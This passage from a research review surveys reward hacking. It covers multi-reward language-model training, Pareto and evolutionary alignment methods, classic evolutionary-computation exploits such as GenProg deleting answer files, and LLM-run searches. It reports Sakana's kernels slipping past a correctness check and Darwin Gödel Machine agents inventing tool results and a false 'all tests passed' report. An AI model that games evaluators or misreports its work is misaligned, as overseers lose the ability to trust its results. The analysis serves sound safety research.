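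*GDPO* (2026) develops the same idea and points out another problem with adding the rewards first. Suppose two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and one answer fails both. GRPO gives the other answer an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both. Normalising the rewards separately gives it 0.71 for one pass and 1.41 for two. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that, in general, adding first turns many different combinations of rewards into the same training signal. Other systems also use GDPO, including *Decomposer* (2026), which converts symbolic music into programs.

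### Reasonable rewards with a bad sum

Equal variances don't help much if one reward is far easier to earn than the other. Two papers from autumn 2026 describe this problem, in which combining individually reasonable rewards creates an incentive that none of them has alone.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse a model that chooses between a careful strategy, which aims for a correct answer, and a short strategy, which aims for a brief one. Suppose the short strategy always earns the brevity reward and is correct 10% of the time, while the careful strategy is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. With 1 point for each success, the short strategy averages 1.10 points and the careful one 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of GRPO without sampling noise, the model converges to the short strategy even if it strongly preferred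 the careful one at first. This holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one.

They then trained language models on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers and a second reward. In one setting, the second reward went to answers under 200 tokens, a target a developer might reasonably set. In the other, it went to negative final answers, an artificial flaw because such answers are correct for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows results for a Qwen model with four billion weights. "Solved" means that at least one of four attempts was correct.

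| Training reward | Solved, with brevity reward | Average length (tokens) | Solved, with negative-answer reward | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 310 | 63% | 4% |
| Equal sum | 22% | 9 | 4% | 100% |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × other | 21% | 9 | 62% | 4% |
| MO-GRPO | 22% | 9 | 2% | 100% |
| Gated reward | 58% | 175 | 63% | 4% |

When the two rewards were summed with equal weight, the model learned to guess an answer in nine tokens without showing any working. Training with MO-GRPO had the same result. MO-GRPO was designed for rewards with very different spreads, but here both rewards were either 0 or 1 and differed in how easy they were to earn.

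Giving correctness 90% of the weight worked in the negative-answer setting but failed in the other. On a smaller Qwen model, it failed in the negative-answer setting too, where 99.9% of answers ended up negative. Li and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's normalisation. If all four answers to a hard problem are wrong and one of them is short, a brevity weight of 0.1 produces rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, which give the short answer an advantage of 1.7. A brevity weight of 1 gives it the same advantage, so the weights have no effect on problems the model can't yet solve.

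The last row of the table shows Li and colleagues' remedy, which gives credit for the second reward only if the answer is correct. A short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. To decide which reward should be the gate, they briefly train the model on each reward alone and choose the one that changes the model's outputs least, because they expect an exploitable reward to pull the model towards behaviour it almost never showed before. This test picked correctness in every setting they tried, but they warn that a small change does not guarantee that a reward matches what people want.

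#### What a population would do with the same rewards

In the two-strategy example, the careful strategy scores 0.91 on correctness and 0.10 on brevity, and the other scores 0.10 and 1.00. Training on the sum eventually eliminates the careful strategy. A population that keeps its Pareto front would still have it, because neither strategy dominates the other.

The evolved front would also include the short strategy, so a developer would have to choose between the two. Weighting the rewards equally selects the short strategy, as it did in training, while any weight above about 53% on correctness selects the careful one. A developer who chooses badly can choose again without retraining.

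Part of the failure comes from the way GRPO normalises scores separately for each problem, rather than from the weighted sum. An evolutionary search that averages each score over many problems before comparing candidates doesn't do this, so it should not lose the weights on hard problems, even when it optimises a weighted sum. Li and colleagues didn't test any evolutionary method, however.

#### A rising total and falling accuracy

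Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, observed the failure during training. They trained a Qwen model on mathematics with equal rewards for accuracy, correct formatting and staying within a length limit. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. A wrong answer that was short and well formatted earned 2 points, and such answers soon dominated. GRPO's groups then contained few correct answers to reinforce, which made recovery difficult.

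Their remedy raises a reward's weight during training when that reward lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. The table gives averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| GRPO, changing weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

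Anyone who judged these models by their average score would choose the one that had become worse at mathematics. A developer using GRPO can avoid that mistake by checking the three scores separately.

The training algorithm also mattered. With equal weights, accuracy was 37.5 under GRPO, 52.5 under GDPO and 54.3 under PPO. Separate normalisation therefore helped here, although it failed in Li and colleagues' experiments. The rewards or the tasks may explain the difference, but neither paper tests this. An evolutionary method that beat plain GRPO on these rewards might still do no better than PPO.

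Yuan and colleagues got smaller gains on open-ended questions, where the three rewards came from one learned reward model and mostly rose together. The average score was 79.5 with changing weights and 78.9 with equal ones. The same reward model produced the final scores, so this part of the study could not have detected a policy that exploited it. They stress that balancing rewards does not show that the rewards are valid.

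### Gradient methods that use a Pareto front

Trade-offs between rewards don't have to be the work of a population. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, train one model by gradients on several rewards and prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, it reaches a Pareto stationary point. At such a point, some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero:

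c₁∇L₁ + c₂∇L₂ + … + c_N∇L_N = 0

where L₁ to L_N are the losses for the N rewards, and the weights c are non-negative and add up to 1. No small change to the model can then improve every reward at once.

This condition does little to prevent hacking. A model that has fully maximised the brevity reward has a zero gradient for that reward, so it meets the condition when all the weight is on brevity. The nine-token guesser could therefore be Pareto stationary, and it could just as easily sit at one end of an evolved front. Li and colleagues likewise write that Pareto optimality among the rewards is not sufficient if the true reward is unknown.

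In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (May 2026), Ba, Zhang and colleagues use Pareto fronts as training targets for an image generator. They first measured how often four reward models agreed with people about which of two images was better. CLIP agreed 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP 88%. They call CLIP and HPS weak and ICT and HP strong, and argue that weak reward models are easier to exploit. Training the generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised its CLIP score by 7.3% but lowered its HPS and HP scores by 2.8% and 4.4%.

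For each prompt, their method generates 50 images in advance and keeps the scores of those on the Pareto front. Training then moves the scores of new images towards that front. A vision-language model checks for early signs of collapse, removes any weak reward model that seems to be causing it, and restores an earlier version of the generator. The remaining strong reward models then help find better targets during training. Unlike GRPO, this method differentiates through the reward models.

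Average scores can hide many images that got worse on some rewards, so Ba and colleagues also counted how many images beat the untuned generator's on all four. After training on HPS alone, 88% of the images were better on HPS, but only 8% were better on all four rewards. Training on an equal sum of the four raised the share that improved on all of them to 13%, and the Pareto method raised it to 17%.

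Ten people also compared pairs of images, shown in random order. They preferred the Pareto method's images to the untuned generator's 76% of the time, and to one weighted sum's 80% of the time. This is better evidence than any of the reward scores because their judgements played no part in training. But it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the fronts, because the method also removed weak reward models. When Li and colleagues adapted the Pareto method's reward rule to language models, the result collapsed to nine-token answers, as it did with the plain sum.

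### Evolving ways to combine expert models

*Evolutionary Soups*, the August 2026 paper by Kong and colleagues, comes closest to testing an evolved front against gradient training on language models. It uses both methods. PPO trains one expert per reward, and evolution then blends the frozen experts. Each expert is a small set of trainable weights added to a shared seven-billion-weight model. Evolution changes only the gating networks, which have about a million weights each and set how much each expert contributes. The mixture can vary by prompt and by layer.

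Each generation works as follows:

1. Make new gating networks by combining the weights of two parents at random and adding noise.
2. Score parents and offspring on a new batch of 1,024 prompts, with a separate reward model for each objective.
3. Discard the dominated networks.
4. Starting from an empty set, repeatedly add the network that increases the set's hypervolume most, until the population is full.

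The last step, greedy hypervolume selection, gives no special protection against an inflated score. In the earlier worked example, it would pick the hack H first, because H alone covers an area of 10, while the best honest solution covers 9.

The population had 20 networks for the task with two objectives (helpfulness and safety) and 40 for the two tasks with three objectives. Those two tasks were conversation, scored for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and summarising, scored for quality, faithfulness and similarity to the source.

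Kong and colleagues measured each method's utility, a weighted sum of rescaled rewards averaged over many possible user preferences. The evolved front beat every other method that lets users change their preferences without retraining. On summarising, for example, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.67 for the next best. On the helpfulness–safety front, it matched the individual experts at the ends and improved on a fixed blend of them in the middle, scoring 0.61 to the blend's 0.52 when both objectives had equal weight.

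They also trained a separate model by gradients for each preference. These models did better than the evolved front on conversation, 0.75 to 0.73, but worse on the other two tasks. The comparison is weak evidence because each gradient-trained model had only one run. On the helpfulness–safety task, the model trained purely for safety scored 0.65 on safety, while the safety expert scored 0.96 after PPO training on the same objective. At least one gradient run therefore seems to have gone wrong.

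#### Was it evolution that helped?

Kong and colleagues changed parts of the method one at a time on the helpfulness–safety task, using two different base models.

| Version | Utility, LLaMA-2 | Hypervolume, LLaMA-2 | Utility, Qwen2 | Hypervolume, Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.776 | 0.807 | 0.806 | 0.888 |
| NSGA-II's selection rule | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.802 | 0.879 |
| Same mixture in every layer | 0.750 | 0.654 | 0.804 | 0.871 |
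| Gating trained by gradients | 0.743 | 0.603 | 0.797 | 0.846 |

Greedy hypervolume selection was slightly better than NSGA-II's rule on both models. The gap in hypervolume was much larger than the full method's run-to-run variation of about 0.001.

The bottom row doesn't isolate the effect of evolution, because the researchers didn't retrain their own gating networks by gradients. They took the results from HoE, another method, which uses PPO to train its own system for choosing among experts. HoE therefore differs in design as well as in how it learns. In the third row, using the same mixture in every layer lowered hypervolume on LLaMA-2 nearly as much as switching to HoE, which shows how much design can matter. The evolutionary search also used 30 GPU-hours on this task, compared with 10 for HoE.

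In a separate experiment, Kong and colleagues continued training the evolved networks with PPO. Some improved and others got worse. They take the mixed results as a sign that the evolved front was already close to the best these experts could achieve, and they attribute the declines to noise in the gradient updates. The experiment shows that PPO didn't reliably improve a finished front, but it didn't test what PPO would have found from the same starting point as evolution.

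#### What fresh prompts guarantee

The new batch of prompts in each generation makes it hard for a network to survive by luck. Kong and colleagues prove a bound on this. If a network's average score on some objective is at least δ below that of every non-dominated network, the probability that it survives T generations by chance is at most ρᵀ, where

ρ = 2 exp(−2Dδ² / (b − a)²)

D is the number of prompts per generation, and a and b are the lowest and highest possible scores. With 1,024 prompts, scores between 0 and 1, and a shortfall of 0.05, ρ is about 0.012, so the chance of surviving three generations is less than two in a million. With a shortfall below about 0.018, the formula gives a value above 1, which puts no limit on the chance of survival.

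The proof assumes that every batch is an independent sample. On the smallest task, the search went through the same 9,998 prompts three times, so the batches were not entirely new, though this is probably a minor problem. A more important limit is that the "true" quality in the theorem is the reward model's average score, so fresh prompts help no more against a consistent bias than re-testing does. Kong and colleagues also say that the theorem doesn't cover adversarial prompts or prompts unlike those in the training data.

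An attempt to make the search more robust kept only networks that did well on both the latest batch and their past batches. This produced a worse front, because it favoured old networks and removed promising new ones before they had built up a record.

### What a better front says about hacking

Higher utility and hypervolume are weak evidence about hacking here, because the reward models that guided the search also produced the final scores, although on new prompts. If the evolved networks had learned to exploit a reward model, both measures would have gone up. Kong and colleagues note that reward models can be gamed, that their Pareto front is optimal only relative to those models, and that gains in measured utility should not be read as gains in true alignment.

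Another difficulty is that PPO trained each expert on a single reward, so each may have learned to exploit flaws in that reward. Evolution could only mix the experts. This might have reduced the influence of bad behaviour that the other reward models penalised, but selection would not have favoured removing behaviour that raised one score and left the others unchanged.

As a partial check, a separate language model rated the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers on the helpfulness–safety task. Kong and colleagues say that its ratings agreed closely with the reward models. They did agree on which answers were dangerous for three harmful requests, about hiding a body, burgling a house and hacking a computer network. The agreement was weaker for harmless questions. In four published examples, on drug testing, holiday destinations, gun laws and firing a gun in a city, the answer with the highest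 helpfulness reward was never the one that the language model rated most helpful. Some of the differences were tiny, and four examples prove little, but they suggest that the answer with the highest proxy score may not be the best one.

#### The choice decides what users get

The network-hacking request shows how much the result depends on who chooses an answer from the evolved front. The table gives the reward models' scores for three of those answers, and higher safety scores mean safer answers.

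| Answer | Helpfulness score | Safety score | What the answer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most helpful by reward | 0.91 | 0.18 | Began to explain how to do it |
| Balanced | 0.65 | 0.74 | Refused and suggested legitimate security resources |
| Safest by reward | 0.30 | 0.79 | Refused without further help |

With equal weights, the balanced answer has the highest average, about 0.70. If the choice depended on this prompt alone, giving helpfulness more than about 68% of the weight would select the dangerous answer. The researchers selected the three answers separately for each prompt, so the table shows how much the front's members can differ, not how one chosen network always behaves. Still, a reasonable-sounding preference such as "mostly helpful" could select a network that gives dangerous answers.

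Defenders of multi-objective search can reply that the problem was clearly visible in the scores. Anyone who looked at the front would see a safety score of 0.18 and could avoid that end, perhaps by requiring a minimum safety score before comparing helpfulness. This is a real advantage, and Vamplew and colleagues had it in mind when they argued for separate rewards.

However, the warning is only as reliable as the safety score. Kong and colleagues also caution that anyone who obtains the experts and the evolved front can easily select a less safe configuration. They recommend treating the method as a research tool and retesting any selected network before using it in a new setting.

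Users can also get a range of trade-offs without evolution, either from fixed blends of gradient-trained experts or from HoE. On the helpfulness–safety task, the evolved front had better options in the middle, where a cautious user would look, but again only as measured by the reward models.

### The comparison nobody has made

*EvoPref* also compares multi-objective evolution with gradient descent and, according to its title, evolution finds more diverse ways of aligning a language model. But diversity alone is weak evidence of resistance to hacking, as the archive of images that fooled a classifier showed. There still seems to be no experiment that optimises an evolved front and a gradient-trained policy on the same flawed rewards, then evaluates both with an independent measure.

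Li and colleagues' mathematics problems would suit such an experiment because exact answers are available. Both methods could train on a brevity reward and a checker that accepts some wrong answers, without access to the exact answers. They would need the same starting model, trainable weights and computing time. The gradient fine-tuning runs should include PPO and a gated or separately normalised reward, since plain GRPO is now known to be a weak baseline. Researchers would fix the rule for choosing a model from the front in advance, then use the exact answers to evaluate the chosen model and measure the share of the front that had learned to exploit the checker's errors.

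The results so far suggest that if the checker were accurate and only the sum of the rewards were misleading, the front should keep a model that solves problems properly, and a sensible selection rule could find it. But if the checker also accepted short wrong answers, those answers would dominate the genuine solutions and replace them.

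## Case reports from evolutionary computation

Evolutionary computation has a long record of reward hacking, but much of it consists of stories researchers told one another. Lehman and colleagues collected these stories by asking for submissions on the field's mailing lists. They chose 32 of the 90 submissions, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, and sorted them into four groups: scores that measured the wrong thing, bugs that evolution exploited, solutions that exceeded expectations, and results that resembled biology. Most of the reward hacking is in the first two groups.

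None of the 32 case reports describes a search that kept a Pareto front. But nearly all of the searches used populations, and some kept a MAP-Elites archive, so the reports show how hacks get into a population and what removes them.

### Creatures that fell over

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from connected blocks. Their bodies and controllers evolved together, typically in populations of 300, and the best fifth survived each generation. On land, a creature's score was its average speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movements but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to travel further. A rigid pole that topples without sliding moves its centre horizontally by half its height, so doubling its height doubles its score.

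To stop tall creatures from scoring by falling over, Sims first ran each simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. Scoring began only after that.

Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump and ran into two exploits. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but sometimes it produced a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then scored creatures by the rise of the block that started closest to the ground, and some scores improved almost tenfold. When Krcah watched these creatures, they were long poles with a few heavy blocks on top. They kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air.

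This somersault would score low if height were measured at whichever block is lowest at each moment, because the head is near the ground when the foot is high. But a better score does not always prevent exploits. When Sims scored jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part, creatures evolved that exploited an error in the simulator's collision code, which threw them into the air when two corners of their bodies touched in a certain way.

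Krcah's published algorithm also groups similar creatures into species to give new designs time to improve. If the jumping experiments used this algorithm, protecting diversity did not prevent the exploits.

### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty computer programs. Its users supply tests, and candidates that pass more tests score higher. In the talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

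In an earlier case, researchers used GenProg to repair a web server that attackers could exploit through POST requests, which browsers use to send data. With five tests, GenProg removed the server's ability to handle POST requests. With a sixth test, it produced a high-quality repair.

Weimer suggests checking whether a test would accept a program that is empty, never finishes or always crashes. GenProg had produced all three kinds. Some of its programs slept forever, which got past a limit on processor time because a sleeping program uses none. These checks take little effort and would help just as much if a gradient-trained model were writing the repairs.

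### One program that corrupted everyone's score

In another GenProg project, the tests compared each program's output with the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers read them and found that they were still broken. According to Lehman and colleagues, one program had deleted the text files, and the test code gave full marks when the files were missing, so every other program got full marks too.

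Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) for this story. That project used populations of 40 programs and chose each parent by tournament, taking the best of three programs drawn at random. Once all 40 have the same score, the tournament picks parents at random. Because the search ended at the first perfect score, it could return almost any program.

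Most hacks benefit only the solution that uses them and its descendants. In this case, one program's hack could affect the entire population because all the programs depended on the same files. Keeping many solutions therefore gave no protection.

An archive could make the damage last longer. Suppose that MAP-Elites tests 500 new candidates before anyone notices the missing files. Each candidate gets a perfect score and takes over its cell unless the cell already holds one. Restoring the files wouldn't remove these candidates, because no legitimate candidate can beat a perfect score. Someone would have to repair the scorer and then re-test the archive. Separate objectives could limit the damage if only one of them used the deleted files. All the candidates would tie on that objective, but the others would still distinguish between them.

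GRPO has a similar weakness if the answers it scores are programs that can alter shared test files. Every answer in a group would then get the same score, so the model would learn nothing from that group. The underlying fault is that candidates can change the scorer. A population makes this fault worse mainly because it stores the false scores.

Schulte and colleagues ran their candidates in a virtual machine, which protects the host computer but not the files inside the virtual machine. To protect the scorer too, researchers can give each candidate a fresh copy of the test files or store the correct answers where candidates can't write to them. Lehman and colleagues report only that changing the score or banning certain behaviours eventually stopped GenProg's exploits.

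### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Charles Ofria's case comes from Avida, a system in which small programs compete to copy themselves. Programs that perform certain computational tasks run faster and therefore replicate faster, but the researchers give them no explicit score.

Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without the effect of faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. This should have kept replication rates from rising, but after a while they began to climb.

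The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but some organisms then evolved to perform the useful tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could then replicate faster. Repeating the test would not have fully solved the problem. With five tests, that organism's chance of passing would fall to about 3%, but one that performed the task a tenth of the time would still pass 59% of the time, though it would get a smaller benefit.

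The fix that worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted, during the run, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms could no longer evade the test by behaving differently in it, because replication was measured in the environment where they competed.

#### What a record of ancestry adds

Lineage tracking is practical in Avida because the software keeps detailed records. Discover (2005) reported that it automatically records every mutation in every organism.

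Researchers could use such records in other population methods to clean up after an exploit. If they found that one elite in an archive of 1,000 exploited a simulator bug, they could trace its ancestry to where the exploit began and re-test everything descended from that point. This would take less time than re-testing the whole archive, but it would miss any solution that evolved the same exploit independently. Developers using gradient fine-tuning can keep a simpler record by saving versions of the model during training. They can return to a version from before the hack, but they lose whatever the model learned afterwards, whereas a population may have other branches that never used the exploit.

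Ofria also had an advantage that most designers lack, because his system could directly measure the replication rate, which was what he wanted to hold constant. A lineage record of reward-model scores would show when the scores rose, but telling whether the answers had improved would still require an independent measure.

### Two exploits in Q*bert

In the game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used a simple form of evolution strategies to train networks to play it and seven other games. At each step, they tested 798 noisy copies of a network with about 1.7 million weights, then combined the best 50 into one new network. Game points were the only objective, and the method kept no archive.

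One network stopped progressing through the first level and repeatedly moved its character off the edge when an enemy was beside it, so that the enemy followed and died. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the character lost a life each time, but the kill earned enough points to regain it. Lehman and colleagues instead attribute the trick to a known bug that stops the game from counting the lost life. If the first account is right, the network was following the game's ordinary rules.

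The other exploit clearly used a bug, which was previously unknown. After the network completed the first level, the game did not move on to the second. Instead, the platforms blinked, and the character collected points while hopping apparently at random. The score approached a million before the time limit, compared with a previous record of about 24,000.

The million-point trick worked in only eight of the network's 30 test games. The average score was still 263,242, about 11 times the old record, so a hack that usually fails can win easily if it scores high enough when it works. The games had different starting conditions but used the same weights, so they don't refute the argument that evolution strategies filter out hacks that break under small changes to the weights.

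Chrabaszcz and colleagues also tested a version of evolution strategies that is closer to a policy-gradient method. Its three Q\*bert runs averaged 12,775, 5,075 and 4,300 points, so none of them found the million-point bug, which the simple version found in one run out of three. If both versions were equally likely to find the bug, a single discovery would come from the simple version half the time, so this difference is almost no evidence that one version is more likely to find it.

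The researchers discovered what the networks were doing by watching them play. They didn't report a fix, and they presented the bug as an example of how evolution strategies can achieve very high scores. Judged by score alone, the result was arguably a success.

### The same behaviour can be a hack or a solution

Two of the MAP-Elites cases show how much depends on what the designers wanted. In the first, Ecarlat and colleagues were collecting many different ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. They disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box only clumsily. MAP-Elites found movements that struck the box in a way that forced the fingers open around it. Once the gripper held the box, the arm could carry it to many positions. The archive rewarded variety in those positions, so a single way of gripping could be useful in many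 cells.

The second case comes from Cully and colleagues' archive of gaits for a six-legged robot. They assumed that no gait could fill the cell in which each foot touched the ground 0% of the time. MAP-Elites filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position didn't count.

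Lehman and colleagues list the forced gripper among the exploited bugs and the elbow gait among the valid solutions. Yet in both cases the search stayed within the designers' rules and did something they had thought impossible. The designers had different aims. Ecarlat and colleagues had meant to rule out grasping, whereas Cully and colleagues wanted as many ways of walking as possible for a robot that might break its legs. If that robot had to carry cargo on its back, the same gait with the same score would be a hack.

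Program repair has similar cases. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective by GenProg's creators, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) discuss a patch that closed a security hole in the PHP programming language but also disabled the replacement of single characters in text. They tested the patch on a web server with 12,000 past PHP requests, and the share of responses that changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that deleting a function may be acceptable if the security hole is severe and no person is available to fix it. It may still be unacceptable for a site that relies on the deleted function.

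An automatic check can't settle such cases unless someone has decided what counts as success. Population methods probably produce them more often, because they use an archive to search for unusual behaviour.

### The cases compared

| Case | Objectives | Archive? | How researchers noticed | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling creatures | One: speed | No | Inspecting the best creatures | Letting creatures fall before scoring |
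| Krcah's jumpers | One at a time: two measures of height | No | Surprisingly high scores, then watching | A new measure, which evolution also exploited; no final fix reported |
| GenProg's empty list | One: tests passed | No | Not described | More tests |
| Deleted answer files | One: weighted sum of tests passed | No | Many sudden perfect scores, then reading the programs | Changing the score or banning behaviours |
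| Ofria's organisms | None set; replication decided survival | No, but Avida records ancestry | Replication rates rose when they should not have | Tracking rates along lineages |
| Q\*bert | One: game points | No | Watching the games | No fix reported |
| Disabled gripper | Variety of box positions | Yes, MAP-Elites | Not described | No fix reported |

When the researchers fixed an exploit, they changed the score, the test or the environment. None fixed one by enlarging the population or adding diversity.

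### Cases with several measures

Robert Feldt's aircraft brake experiment, also in the collection, is more relevant to multi-objective search because a single bug satisfied several measures at once. In 1997, Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that bring aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. Good solutions should have taken many generations, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved software braked so hard that the calculated force became too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. This made the stresses on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot all look ideal.

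Treating these stresses as separate objectives would not have helped, because the exploit would have scored perfectly on each. A separate limit on brake pressure might have exposed the exploit, because pressure is an input to the faulty calculation.

Peter Bentley had more success using several measures to evolve tables. His system scored separate features, such as whether the top was flat, whether the table stood upright under a load and whether it was light enough to carry. It produced several usable designs, and one of the tables stayed in use for nearly two decades. A few simple measures can describe a good table fairly completely, but not a helpful answer from a chatbot.

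The best-documented failures in searches that did keep a Pareto front are still the offline design experiments, where a surrogate's errors shrank some fronts to one or two solutions. Lehman and Stanley, in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, note that populations of virtual creatures tend to converge on whichever body plan selection can most easily exploit. Their diversity method rewards differences between creatures to prevent this, so it might have kept some walking creatures alongside Sims's falling ones.

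### How the stories were selected

This collection has many well-documented cases of reward hacking in populations, and one would be enough to disprove the claim that populations prevent it. The gripper case also shows that a MAP-Elites archive can fill with behaviour its designers had tried to rule out.

The collection can't show how often hacking happens, because researchers sent in stories that had surprised them and nobody counted the uneventful runs. Lehman and colleagues then published a selection they call "greatest hits". They believe flawed scores are probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people, but that judgement only compares kinds of surprise and doesn't give a rate per experiment.

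Ordinary papers have the opposite bias, because they tend to leave such events out. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons: surprise seems too subjective for a scientific paper, the exploit often has little to do with the research question, and authors usually report only the experiments that finally worked. For example, Schulte and colleagues describe programs that ignored commands to stop, but never mention the deleted files. They acknowledge that a repair could damage behaviour that the tests don't cover, but say this "has not been a problem in practice".

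Researchers also could report only the exploits they noticed, and these were conspicuous. Creatures somersaulted, scores rose tenfold, or broken programs got full marks. If an exploit had raised a score by 5% and looked normal on video, the researchers might have published it as an improvement. Such subtle hacks may be more common than the famous ones, and they would be the hardest to spot in an archive or an average score.

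The stories are even weaker evidence on whether evolution produces more or less reward hacking than gradient training. The collection covers only evolutionary systems, so it has no gradient runs on the same tasks. Reinforcement learning has similar stories, such as the boat that circled to collect power-ups, but comparing the two sets would mostly measure how eagerly each field records such stories.

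Program repair shows how a field can move from anecdotes to measured rates. Le Goues and colleagues say that overfitting, where a patch passes the available tests but doesn't meet the full specification, has become a major research topic. Researchers now check patches with tests that the search never used. One evaluation of 956 bugs found that patches from GenProg and a similar tool were unlikely to increase the share of these independent tests that a program passed. Another found that novice programmers also overfitted, and that the automated tools did no worse. Researchers could use such tests to compare evolved patches with those written by gradient-trained language models.

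## Observations of evolutionary search run by language models

GenProg altered programs more or less at random. Since 2025, many evolutionary searches over programs have used a language model to write the changes. The model can read a program, suggest why it scored badly and rewrite it, so these searches need far fewer attempts than random changes would. The model can also write code that exploits the scoring program, or reuse a trick from an earlier candidate.

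### How the loop works

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe its loop:

1. The user supplies a few simple programs and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns a score.
2. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs.
3. A language model reads them, along with any advice from the user, and writes altered versions.
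4. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the best of them become possible parents for later rounds.

An archive stores programs between rounds. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) applies a similar loop to GPU code and shows the model both high-scoring and unusual programs from its archive. The paper likens this design to MAP-Elites and to island methods, which evolve several partly separate populations.

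The search takes no gradient steps because the language model's weights stay fixed. But developers often train such models with reinforcement learning beforehand, and any tendency to cheat from that training may reappear in the programs the model writes.

Exploits can also spread in more ways than in older methods. A new program starts from its parent's code, but the model can borrow from any other program in its prompt. In the setting that Georgiev and colleagues used most, programs also build on earlier results. Each program is a search procedure with a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far. If that object has a falsely high score, later programs start from it.

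### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. It was meant to replace operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, with faster code. A kernel's score was its speed relative to PyTorch, provided its output passed a correctness check. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company claimed kernels could run 10 to 100 times faster.

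A memory flaw in the evaluation code let some kernels avoid the correctness check. A kernel that skips part of the calculation can easily run faster than one that does all of it, so the search favoured kernels that used the flaw.

Outsiders found the problem, and they could test the kernels only because Sakana AI had released more than the scores. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, credits a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that another user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up, and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a bug in the code. Sakana AI then published a correction that thanked readers for testing the kernels, which is reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*.

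The flaw was in the evaluator, so the evaluator has to be repaired. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes the precautions in a later kernel-writing system. The system isolates the output of the PyTorch reference program, because a kernel might otherwise return an answer the reference had left in memory. It also rejects code that alters the timer or the evaluator, and restores numerical settings that a kernel could change to gain speed. The prompt discourages cheating, but the system does not rely on the prompt for enforcement. The same precautions would work on kernels from a model trained by reinforcement learning.

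### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to coding agents, programs that let a language model read, edit and run code. At each step, an agent from the archive edits its own code to make a new agent, which then attempts some programming tasks. The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, however low its score.

This archive helped with ordinary search. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%, while a version that always built on the latest agent did worse.

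The hacking occurred in a side experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations to see whether it could evolve agents that made up tool results less often. When a conversation grew long, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one case, it invented a report that all its tests had passed.

The researchers had the agent's code attach special markers to each real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a call. An agent could earn up to 1 point on a task for avoiding such imitations, and up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over three tasks.

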